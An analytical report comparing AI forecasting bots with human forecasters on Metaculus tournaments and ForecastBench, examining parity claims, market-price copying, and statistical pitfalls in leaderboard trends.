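Here $p_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gave to the actual outcome, and $k$ is the number of members. A team can still score worse than its best member. If the answer is Yes, the bot that said 90% beats the combined forecast.

The gain is zero if all the members agree and grows as they disagree more. The median, which Metaculus uses for yes-or-no questions, doesn't have the same guarantee but usually has a similar effect.

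In Spring 2026, combining forecasters into teams seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2, the top bot on the bot-only questions, scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team. The difference between two peer scores is nearly the same as a head-to-head score, so we can use this figure to put teams and individuals on one scale. All the scores except the individual bot's are derived, and they are approximate because GreeneiBot2 skipped five questions.

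| Forecaster | Average peer score on the shared questions |
|---|---|
| Pro team | 25.0 |
| Bot team | 23.8 |
| Average of the ten Pros, scored singly | 22.6 |
| GreeneiBot2 | 20.5 |
| Average of six bots from the bot team, scored singly | 18.0 |

Combining the Pros' forecasts gave a score about 2.4 points higher than a typical Pro's, while combining the bots' forecasts gave a score about 6 points higher than a typical team member's. The bots' gain is probably larger than that, because the other four bots on the team finished outside the top 20 on these questions. We would expect the bots to gain more if they disagreed with one another more than the Pros did, which is plausible because the Pros could read each other's forecasts.

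Bot teams of two to ten members all scored around −2 against the Pros, and a team of four did best. The differences among them are too small to mean much, as Metaculus notes. Choosing the team of four because it scored best would also bring back the winner's curse. The main comparison avoids this by using a team of ten, the size Metaculus had already used in 2025.

Larger teams of bots did clearly worse, because each added bot was a weaker forecaster. In Spring 2026, the score declined as teams grew beyond ten members and levelled off at about 50. In Summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Combining forecasts cancels errors that members make in different directions, but it can't remove an error most of them share.

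### Single bots against single Pros

Someone choosing between one bot and one human expert needs to compare them individually. Metaculus ranked each bot and Pro on the questions they shared in Spring 2026, and Pros took the top nine places. GreeneiBot2 was tenth and Preseen-Atlas eleventh, both ahead of only one Pro.

No single comparison here is conclusive. GreeneiBot2's interval, from 14.4 to 26.5, contains every Pro's average. The ninth-placed Pro beat it by 90 points in total, less than one point per question, and nearly all of that margin came from questions the bot skipped.

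The overall pattern is stronger evidence than the individual gaps. With 173 bots and only ten Pros, the bots had many more chances of an unusually lucky score, yet only two of them passed even the lowest-ranked Pro. However, the Pros discussed the questions and probably shared much of their luck, so their nine high places are not nine independent results.

In Summer 2026, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten. This may be progress for the bots, but it could also be noise, because scores around tenth place in Spring were so close that a few questions could have moved several entrants into or out of the top ten. The field's growth to 274 bots matters less, since it would raise the luckiest bot's expected score by only about half a point (derived).

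Individual bots have improved a lot since 2024, when the Pros' median forecast beat every bot that had answered at least half of the shared questions (34 bots in Q3 and 32 in Q4). Most of the gaps were statistically significant. Liptay advised against putting much weight on these comparisons, since with enough bots one will do well by chance, but none of these bots did well enough to beat the Pros.

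### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup that ended in June 2025, the best bot came 25th. That summer a bot from Mantic, a London start-up, finished eighth of 549, becoming the first bot to reach the top ten. In Spring 2026 Preseen's bot came third, behind two humans. AI systems took the top two places in the Summer 2026 Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

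Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) reports that Mantic won, ahead of 676 entrants. An AI agent wrote the article, so it is a weak source for the exact number. Its title wrongly calls the entrants superforecasters. Anyone can enter the Cup, and most entrants are casual forecasters.

The standings changed a lot near the end. On 20 August the bot laertes led with 661 points, the human forecaster benshindel had 621, and manticAI was fifth with 533. To win, manticAI had to make up 128 points on laertes after that date.

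A swing of that size is unremarkable in a contest of about fifty questions. In the Spring 2026 bot tournament, the standard deviation per question was about 32 points for a leading bot's scores and about 18 for the score differences between the bot team and the Pro team. If the difference between two Cup entrants varies by a similar amount, its total over fifty questions has a standard deviation of 130 to 230 points. The 128 points between first and fifth are therefore at most one standard deviation. A true gap would have to be at least 7 to 13 points per question to show up reliably in one season (all derived). Cup scores average over a question's lifetime, so their spread may differ, but probably not by enough to make one season decisive.

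Ben Wilson, who runs the bot comparisons at Metaculus, gave a similar warning after Mantic finished eighth in 2025. He said that 60 questions was a small sample and that many of the entrants were amateurs (press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) adds that Mantic's score was a little over 80% of the top human forecasters' average.

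In Spring 2026, a Metac Bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Everyone ahead of it was in that smaller group, so a winning bot has only about fifty serious rivals.

Astral Codex Ten noted in early July that four of the Spring 2026 top ten were also in the top ten of the Summer Cup so far. Two were humans, benshindel and MarcosO, and two were bots, manticAI and laertes. Preseen-Chestnut, which had also done well in the spring, was in 40th place. If only the 54 regulars could reach the top ten, all of them returned, and their places were random, about two would repeat on average, and four or more would repeat about 7% of the time (derived). The overlap is therefore some evidence of lasting skill, but weaker evidence than a field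 of a thousand would suggest.

The Cup also differs from the Pro comparison, in which Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. On its main site, Metaculus shows participants the Community Prediction while questions are open. A bot in the Cup may therefore be able to start from the crowd's forecast and improve on it, which takes less skill than matching the crowd without seeing its forecast.

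The Cup's results over several seasons are still useful evidence. The best bot moved from 25th place to first in little over a year, and bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. Luck is less likely to explain five top-ten places than one win, although bots that use the same models may get lucky together. The next Cup runs on Metaculus until 1 January 2027.

### Two readings of the evidence

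Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. But he says tournament results of this kind are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. His caution is somewhat more credible because it runs against his commercial interest in the bots.

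He attributes their progress to research capacity. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. He also lists weaknesses, such as failing to read some web pages, overconfidence, and missing connections that other forecasters would have made.

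In July 2026, Scott Alexander called humans and bots too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better elsewhere. He extended a Metaculus trend line to estimate that the best bots scored about 31 points and the Pros 36. Because bots were gaining 0.9 points a month, he expected parity in about six months.

By November Alexander was more confident. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench. The Pro comparisons are consistent with "equal" for teams, if a gap of four or five points counts as equal. They don't support "beat", because the bot team has not yet won a season and a single bot is still more likely than not to lose to a single Pro.

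Alexander limits the claim to traditional questions, which ask whether something will happen. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

Even if bots match the best human forecasters, both can be badly wrong. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one.

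## What does the parity result on ForecastBench compare?

ForecastBench compares bots with 39 superforecasters who forecast in a single round in July 2024. Today's bots have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. Metaculus, by contrast, gives its bots and Pros the same questions in the same few days.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of the best model of the time on 200 questions that both answered (p < 0.001). Superforecasters and models have not answered the same questions since, so every later comparison is indirect.

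### Scoring entrants who answered different questions

ForecastBench generates its dataset questions from templates. For example, entrants might forecast whether the Philippines will have more riots over a coming month than its recent average. They give up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, with deadlines from a week to ten years away, and one forecast for each market question. The prompt for a market question includes the price on the prediction market it came from, or the crowd's forecast if the site has no trading, as of ten days before forecasts are due.

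Some questions are much harder than others. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that differences in difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance on ForecastBench questions. The benchmark therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (p - y)^2 - \gamma + C$$

Here $\gamma$ is the question's estimated difficulty, and $C$, the average difficulty of all questions, puts the result back on the usual scale.

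On a market question, $\gamma$ is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price is 30% and the event happens, the market's error is 0.49. An entrant who forecast 40% has an error of 0.36 and beats the market by 0.13. An entrant's adjusted market score is therefore its average margin over the market, plus a constant.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered. Its *two-way fixed effects* model splits each score into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question. In an invented example, the superforecasters score 0.10 in 2024 and model X scores 0.15 on the same questions. In 2025, on new questions, X scores 0.20 and bot Y scores 0.16. The superforecasters beat X by 0.05 and Y beats X by 0.04, so the model estimates that the superforecasters are 0.01 better than Y.

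This works only if X is equally good in both years. A model's knowledge goes out of date, and if that made X's score 0.02 worse in 2025, the questions would look harder than they were and the true gap would be 0.03. To limit this, the institute stops using a model in the estimate a year after its training data ends.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the comparison between them ran entirely through other models.

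The institute tested the adjustment on simulated entrants whose true accuracy it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for a peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The simulation supports using the adjustment to rank a whole field, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular gap between two entrants is real.

ForecastBench averages the market and dataset scores with equal weight and reports the result on a scale called the Brier Index:

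$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{average adjusted score}}\right)$$

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (March 2026) and at first called it strictly proper. Readers pointed out that it isn't, because on a single question the best answer would be 0% or 100%. With hundreds of questions the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears, so the correction matters little in practice.

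The superforecasters' overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight, so a few market questions have a lot of influence. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved, compared with 521 dataset results. Those 521 results are also far from independent, because they come from about 110 questions with several deadlines each (derived).

The institute chose the 50-day wait for new entrants after studying how quickly rankings settle. On market questions, its measure of stability levels off at 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean a fixed order. After 50 days, the rankings are stable enough to separate strong entrants from weak ones, though about 30% of those in the top quarter still drop out of it.

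A separate preliminary leaderboard ranks entrants on dataset questions alone once at least 225 results are in, usually after about ten days. The institute considers these early rankings robust. However, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still was in mid-April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses.

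### The July 2026 claim

In April 2026, the superforecasters were significantly better than each of the five highest-ranked AI entrants, according to a copy of the main leaderboard in Murphy's paper. Three months later, this was no longer true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tests the null hypothesis that an entrant is as accurate as the superforecasters. It reports one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

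None of these p-values is low enough to reject equality, but the tests could easily have missed a real gap. In April, the published intervals implied a standard error of about 0.9 index points for the superforecasters and 0.5 for Cassi's system at the time, or about 1.0 for the gap between them. If the July intervals were similar, the test would have detected a true superforecaster lead of about 2.6 points 80% of the time (all derived). Kučinskas and colleagues estimated that the best language models gained 2.4 points between October 2024 and October 2025. The superforecasters could therefore have been ahead by about a year of language-model progress, and the test would still have had a fair chance of missing it.

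The institute has not published a margin for an equivalence test. With the same standard error, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a superforecaster lead of about 1 point, with a 90% interval from roughly −0.6 to 2.8 points (derived).

The winner's curse applies to Cassi's result too, since it was the best of a large field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who said, before the parity claim, that with enough evaluations some AI system would pass the human mark by chance.

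The institute's second finding was that Cassi's system outscored the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The institute gives this more weight than success on dataset questions, which reward looking up data and calculating base rates, because market questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgment. In August, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The gap between their margins over the market price was 0.0047 in Brier score, with a standard error of about 0.012 (derived), so luck could easily explain it.

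The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time, and that the results could change as more questions resolved. Because many of the intervals overlapped, it considered the data more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

### Every entrant against the market price

A bot that sees a market price can do well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, its forecast was exactly the price shown.

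*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from August 2026, calculates the score that such copying earns. Under the adjustment for market questions, someone who submits the due-date price has a margin of exactly zero, so their index depends only on $C$, which was then 0.0769. That gives 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives an index of 70.9.

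| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |

The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Seeing the price raises their score by about 16 points, but they still score lower than they would by copying it. Of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard, 75% scored no higher than copying the price would have.

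An entrant with web access could look up the current market price just before submitting, as Bastani and colleagues pointed out, so 72.3 is a fairer estimate of what bots with search tools can achieve by copying. Dominus instead treats 70.9 as the score for adding nothing and says that nobody could copy the due-date price.

The post then tests the 527 entries that have at least 50 resolved market questions. It uses a bootstrap to check whether each entry's average margin over the market price differs from zero. With the false discovery rate held to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

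The post describes this as a test against the price that entrants saw, but the scores it uses subtract the error of the due-date price. An entrant that copied the price in its prompt exactly would score about 0.0076 worse than the due-date price and could count as significantly worse. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they were shown.

The result that none was better is also weaker than it sounds. With 527 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0001 to pass on its own. The superforecasters have only 57 resolved questions, so they would have needed a margin of about 0.032 (derived) to reach that level, nearly twice their actual margin of 0.017.

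Two entries were significantly ahead of the price before the correction, Cassi by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). About 90 of the 527 entries could plausibly have been no better or worse than the price, and about two of those would be significantly ahead by luck alone.

Dominus argues that these two can still be read without the correction, because they were chosen before the analysis. The institute had named Cassi in July, and Good Judgment had named the superforecasters in its reply. A test of a forecaster chosen in advance counts as one test, however many others are run alongside it.

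That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who became the benchmark's human reference group in 2024, before any of their questions had resolved. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it had the top score. The August analysis reused many of the results behind that score. If 90 entries had no real edge and their luck was independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of them reached a p-value of 0.004 or lower (derived). A cleaner test would use only the market questions that resolved after the July announcement.

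The institute's parity claim compares the leading bots with superforecasters, while the post's 527 tests check whether anyone is better than the market, so the two are compatible. Cassi and the superforecasters could be equally accurate and both slightly better than the market price. The xAI and Google DeepMind entries are close to the superforecasters on the overall score, half of which comes from dataset questions. On market questions, they have no demonstrated advantage over the price.

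Murphy's paired tests suggest the same division for xAI. They compare entrants with a baseline that copies the market price on market questions and uses historical base rates on dataset questions. On 100 market questions from October 2025, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 1.9 index points below the baseline, which was not significant. On dataset questions it scored 4.7 points above the baseline, which was highly significant. An earlier Cassi system scored 82.0 on 200 market questions, while copying the price scored 81.5.

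*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches the harsher conclusion that leading language models' forecasts contained almost no information beyond the market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds. Superforecasters' forecasts contained much more. The preprint appeared in June, before Cassi's new system reached the main leaderboard.

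A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would give a similar probability on those. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment responded to the parity claim eight days later in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment normally has them discuss questions and revise their answers. Its April article adds that they had little time for many questions, with an average of about eight people forecasting each one. A basic Good Judgment project uses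 at least 16.

The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters doing well, but the point about teamwork has independent support. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth season, superforecasters in teams scored about 10% better than those trading alone in a prediction market, though the two groups also combined their forecasts differently. On ForecastBench's market questions, a Brier score about 6% better for the superforecasters would have erased Cassi's lead (derived). The 2024 round therefore probably understates what a well-organised group of superforecasters could do.

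A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post argued that comparing one language model with the median of a human crowd is unfair to the model, since a crowd usually beats its typical member. That objection applies to a single model such as GPT-4.5 but matters less for Cassi, whose system combines several models.

The baseline's age is a problem mainly because the questions differ. On market questions, the superforecasters' margin over the market price is fixed once a question resolves, although the published index drifts because $C$ changes with the pool of questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual mix of easy and hard market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their margin only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

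That check doesn't test the adjustment's assumption that market prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. Cassi's margin was harder to achieve than the superforecasters' if markets became more accurate over that period, and easier if they became less accurate.

Good Judgment also points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered largely from databases, so they do not test judgment alone. Developers have also had two years to study the dataset templates, which were new to the superforecasters. Both are fair objections to a broad claim about forecasting, but they do not show that the bots' scores on these questions are wrong.

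Good Judgment says that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or copy. Dominus's analysis, published four weeks later, partly answers this. A system that only repeated prices would not score 76.6 except by luck, so Cassi probably adds something to the price, though the reservation about how it was selected still applies. What it adds is unclear from the data.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasons showed that it relied on market prices. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 cut, which they put at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes about eight such decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen related events. A correct forecast of 100% is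 also weak evidence of skill when the market is already above 90%.

The company also mentioned Metaculus's Pros, who had led the bots "by a large margin" in every comparison published by then. The much closer Spring and Summer 2026 results came out later.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Alexander, writing in November after speaking to its staff, still cited the July announcement. Good Judgment expects the new round to "merely reset the clock" if it has the same design, and would prefer a continuing contest with updates, several question formats and topics chosen by decision-makers.

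A new round in which bots and superforecasters again answered the same questions would remove the need for the adjustment, but it would not quickly settle whether the bots match the superforecasters. If the score differences between Cassi and the new superforecasters varied as much from question to question as the 2024 superforecasters' margin over the market price did, detecting a true gap of 0.01 in Brier score would take about 330 resolved market questions (derived). The 2024 round included 90, and 33 of them were still open two years later.

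## Does a rising top score mean the systems are improving?

The winner of the Q4 2024 bot tournament averaged 13.2 points per question, and the winner of Spring 2026 averaged 18.9. The bots may have improved, but a top score can also rise because more bots entered, the field or the scoring scale changed, or the questions were easier.

### More entrants

Liptay counted 55 bots in Q3 2024, and 44 entered the following season. According to Metaculus, the field then grew to 96 in Q2 2025, 134 in autumn 2025 and 173 in spring 2026. Wilson reports 274 for summer 2026.

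The top score tends to rise as more bots enter, even if the bots are no better. Among 44 equally good bots, the luckiest finishes about 2.20 standard errors above its true score on average, and among 274 it finishes about 2.85 above. With a standard error of 2 points, going from 44 bots to 274 adds only about 1.3 points to the top score (derived).

A larger field is also more likely to include a very good bot. If true scores have a standard deviation of 7 and the newcomers resemble the earlier entrants, the best true score among 274 bots will be about 4.5 points higher than among 44 (derived), even if no developer has improved a bot.

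Neither effect explains the bots' gain against the Pros. Metaculus picks the bot team on questions the Pros did not answer, so the extra luck does not affect the comparison. The extra skill does, but on the same assumptions, growth from 96 to 173 bots would raise the average true score of the ten chosen by only about 1.8 points (derived), while the bot team gained 18.8 points over that period.

### Records never fall

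Charts of AI progress often show the best score so far. That curve cannot fall, even if every new model is worse than the last.

Suppose a company releases 20 models one after another, all with the same true score, and each model's measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The best score so far will average about 1.1 points above the true score after two models, 2.3 after five, 3.1 after ten and 3.7 after all 20. On average, between three and four of the models will set a record (all figures derived). A line drawn through those records would slope upwards even though the models had not improved.

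The FutureEval model leaderboard, on which Metaculus compares language models running the same prompt, has a real example. One 2026 version, in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, includes four OpenAI models at their high reasoning setting. In order of release, they are:

| Model | Score | Best so far (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
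| GPT-5.2 | 13.4 | 16.1 |

A straight line fitted to all four scores is almost flat, while the best score so far rises by 1.6 points. Other companies' models improved more clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.5, compared with 12.3 for Opus 4.1, which had a smaller reasoning budget.

Metaculus fits its trend line only to "frontier models", the ones that set a new record. This selects models that were lucky as well as good, so the line is probably a little too high. The bias matters less when progress is fast, because a model that is much better than its predecessors will set a record even without luck. A less biased line would use each company's main model, chosen at release before anyone had seen its scores.

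### Scores that depend on the field

Peer scores sum to zero in every season, so they don't measure whether the whole field has improved. If every bot's log score rose by 0.10 on every question, every peer score would stay the same.

Weak newcomers raise the peer scores of the bots already in the field. If 44 more bots joined a field of 44, each 20 points worse than the original average, every original bot's peer score would rise by about 10 points (derived). The rise in the winning score from 13.2 to 18.9 is therefore weak evidence of progress.

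The score gap between two bots in the same season is more useful. In Q4 2024, pgodzinai averaged 13.2 and GreeneiBot2 7.6, according to Metaculus. In Spring 2026 they averaged 13.5 and 18.9. GreeneiBot2 went from 5.6 points behind to 5.4 points ahead, which is evidence that it improved relative to pgodzinai, although luck affects both gaps.

An entrant's Brier score depends on which questions are asked, though not on the other entrants. Dominus reports that the market price had a Brier score of 0.100 on the 57 resolved market questions from the superforecasters' 2024 round on ForecastBench, and about 0.077 across all the benchmark's market questions. Someone who copied the price on both sets would seem to have improved by 0.023, though only the questions had changed. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best language models improve by about 0.016 a year, so this difference would look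 like nearly a year and a half of progress (derived).

A top score can also stay the same while models improve. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 still led the language models on ForecastBench's market questions, although the benchmark had tested several newer ones. Its forecasts mostly repeated the market prices in its prompt, and a newer model could not gain much by repeating the same prices. The record was improving by 0.015 a year among models that saw the prices, compared with 0.036 among those that did not.

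### The superforecasters' falling score

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment is meant to make scores comparable over time. It does this for the margin over the market price, but the published score still changes. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although they had not made a new forecast since July 2024.

The cause is the constant $C$, the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.0173 better than the market's, so their published index is

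$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C - 0.0173}\right)$$

As more questions resolved, the pool's average difficulty rose by 37%, and the index fell. The table uses Dominus's figures and one from Good Judgment for the best AI entrant in April.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, $C$ | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' margin over the market | 0.0173 | 0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
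| Index for matching the market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Best AI entrant's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The best AI gained about 5 points in four months (derived), since the April entrant's 75.8 would be about 71.8 on the August scale. The unadjusted scores in the last row differ by only 0.8 points. Comparing the August AI score with the superforecasters' April score would mislead more, putting the AI almost four points behind when it was actually one point ahead.

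Changing $C$ changes even the gaps between entrants. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3 with the same forecasts and outcomes. Dominus recommends quoting the margin itself.

The benchmark also changed its scale. Until 4 March 2026 its leaderboard file listed Brier scores, where lower is better, and since then it has listed the Brier Index, where higher is better. The column names stayed the same, so a program that tracks the file over time could miss the change. A person would notice it, because the superforecasters' overall score went from 0.086 to 70.6.

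### Fixed points of comparison

The FutureEval model leaderboard, which Metaculus launched in February 2026, avoids several of these problems. Every model runs in the Metac Bots' setup, which Metaculus has changed only slightly since 2024, so a higher score mostly reflects a better model. But the shared prompt may suit some models better than others, and the leaderboard doesn't measure how well a model could forecast with a better harness.

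The scores also have a fixed zero, because Metaculus sets GPT-4o to 0. It computes one skill score for each model from head-to-head scores, linking models that share no questions through others that overlap with both, much as ForecastBench does for its dataset questions. Adding weak models does not raise the other models' scores the way it would raise their peer scores. GPT-5.1 at its high setting averaged 11.3 in a Spring 2026 ranking of Metac Bots alone and 16.1 on the model leaderboard. The two scores differ largely because the scales have different zeros.

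Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first one, because a model's knowledge goes out of date. GPT-4o began in Q3 2024, so if the rule applies to it too, it shares no counted questions with models released after the summer of 2025. Those models would then be linked to GPT-4o, the zero point of the scale, only through comparisons with other models. If each link has a standard error of 2 points, a chain of two links has a standard error of about 2.8 points (derived).

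Human forecasters are another reference point. Good Judgment, which criticised ForecastBench's 2024 baseline, welcomed Metaculus's practice of collecting new forecasts from its Pros.

Fresh forecasts bring a different problem, since the people making them can use AI. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. If Pros get similar help, and the help improves each year, the gap between Pros and bots will shrink by less than the bots have improved. A gap of zero would then mean that the bots match people who work with AI.

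The human lines on the model leaderboard can also move, because they are running averages over every question that both humans and bots have answered since 2024. A strong or weak season for the Pros therefore shifts the line that the models are meant to reach.

### The trend and the projected dates

Metaculus estimates that frontier models are improving by about 0.9 points a month but gives no uncertainty interval. The scores of three models give a rough idea of the uncertainty. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 0 by definition. The high-reasoning version of o3, from April 2025, scores 14.5, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scores 19.5. The gain was about 1.3 points a month between the first two models and 0.7 between the last two (derived).

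On the same scale the Pros score 36, so Opus 4.5 was about 16.5 points behind. At 0.9 points a month, closing that gap would take about 18 months from the model's release, until June 2027, which is the date Metaculus projects. The same calculation gives December 2026 at 1.3 points a month and November 2027 at 0.7. If luck raised Opus 4.5's score by 2 points, the projected date is about two months too early.

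The June 2027 date is for bots that use a single prompt. The July estimate in Astral Codex Ten, which put the best bots at about 31, came from extending the same line and adding nine months of progress for their harnesses.

That estimate can already be checked against the Spring 2026 season. At 0.9 points a month, a score of 31 in July implies about 27 in late February, the middle of the season, which is about 9 points behind the Pros (derived). In that season, GreeneiBot2 was 4.5 points behind the Pro team, and the bot team was 1.25 behind. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but the trend line seems to overstate how far the best bots were behind the Pros. Several people in the field had told Alexander that the nine-month figure was too low.

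ForecastBench's projections can be checked more directly, because most of the dates have passed or the event has already been announced.

| What would reach the superforecasters' score | Projection made | Projected date | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | October 2025 | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market questions | October 2025 | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | An AI system first ranked higher in late June 2026 |
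| All questions, Brier score | October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | Parity announced in July 2026 |
| All questions, Brier score | March 2026 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 | As above |
| All questions, Brier Index | March 2026 | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 | As above |

The October 2025 projections by Bastani and colleagues were all within about four months of the event. That is a good result, though the intervals were so wide that the event was likely to fall inside them. The interval for all questions spans 25 months.

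The July announcement was also based on an easier standard than the projection. The projected date is when the trend line reaches the superforecasters' score, but the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity because it could not show in its tests that the leading systems were worse than the superforecasters.

Projections made closer to the event were less accurate. In March 2026, four months before the announcement, Kučinskas and colleagues put parity a year or more away. Scoring the same forecasts with the Brier Index instead of the Brier score moved their projected date from March to May 2027. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other, and they had no strong evidence for preferring either. Their intervals cover uncertainty in fitting a straight line to a few record holders over about two years, but not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down.

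A single new entrant can also score ahead of the trend. Cassi's leading system, which entered in May 2026, used an improved pipeline for gathering information.

It is unclear whether the trend will continue past the human level, but Alexander expects an answer within a year or two. He quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that humans are already close to the limit this puts on accuracy. If they are right, extending the past trend in a straight line will overestimate how well AI will perform.

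The two 2026 seasons with Pros are not yet enough to tell which of these possibilities is right. At 0.9 points a month, the bot team would have gained about 3.6 points between Spring and Summer. The measured gain was 1.0, which is too imprecise to rule out either that trend or no progress. If future seasons are as noisy as these two, detecting a steady gain of 0.9 points a month with 80% power would require comparing two seasons about a year apart (derived).

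## What does a win show about the way the bot was built?

If bots have improved faster than the language models inside them, their harnesses explain part of the improvement. A developer who wants a good harness will naturally look at the winner's. GreeneiBot2's maker describes a Python program that runs several kinds of research at once. It collects news through AskNews, reports from Perplexity and results from a GPT-5 search, and it takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Language models then make several forecasts, which the program combines. Metaculus relayed this description but declined to attribute the bot's score to any part of it.

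GreeneiBot2's results on 288 questions support the claim that it forecast well in Spring 2026, but the bot is a single observation for the claim that screenshots improve forecasts. More questions would give a more precise estimate of the bot's true score. They would not show which parts of the program produced it. The screenshots could have raised the score, had no effect, or lowered it while the rest of the program made up the difference.

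### Changing one thing at a time

The Metac Bots come closest to an experiment, because they share a prompt and usually differ only in the model or the search tool. Their clearest result is that the higher reasoning-effort setting scored better in all eight pairs Metaculus ran in Spring 2026. GPT-5.1 rose from 4.6 points per question to 11.3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 6.2 to 8.9, and GPT-5.2 from 6.5 to 8.6.

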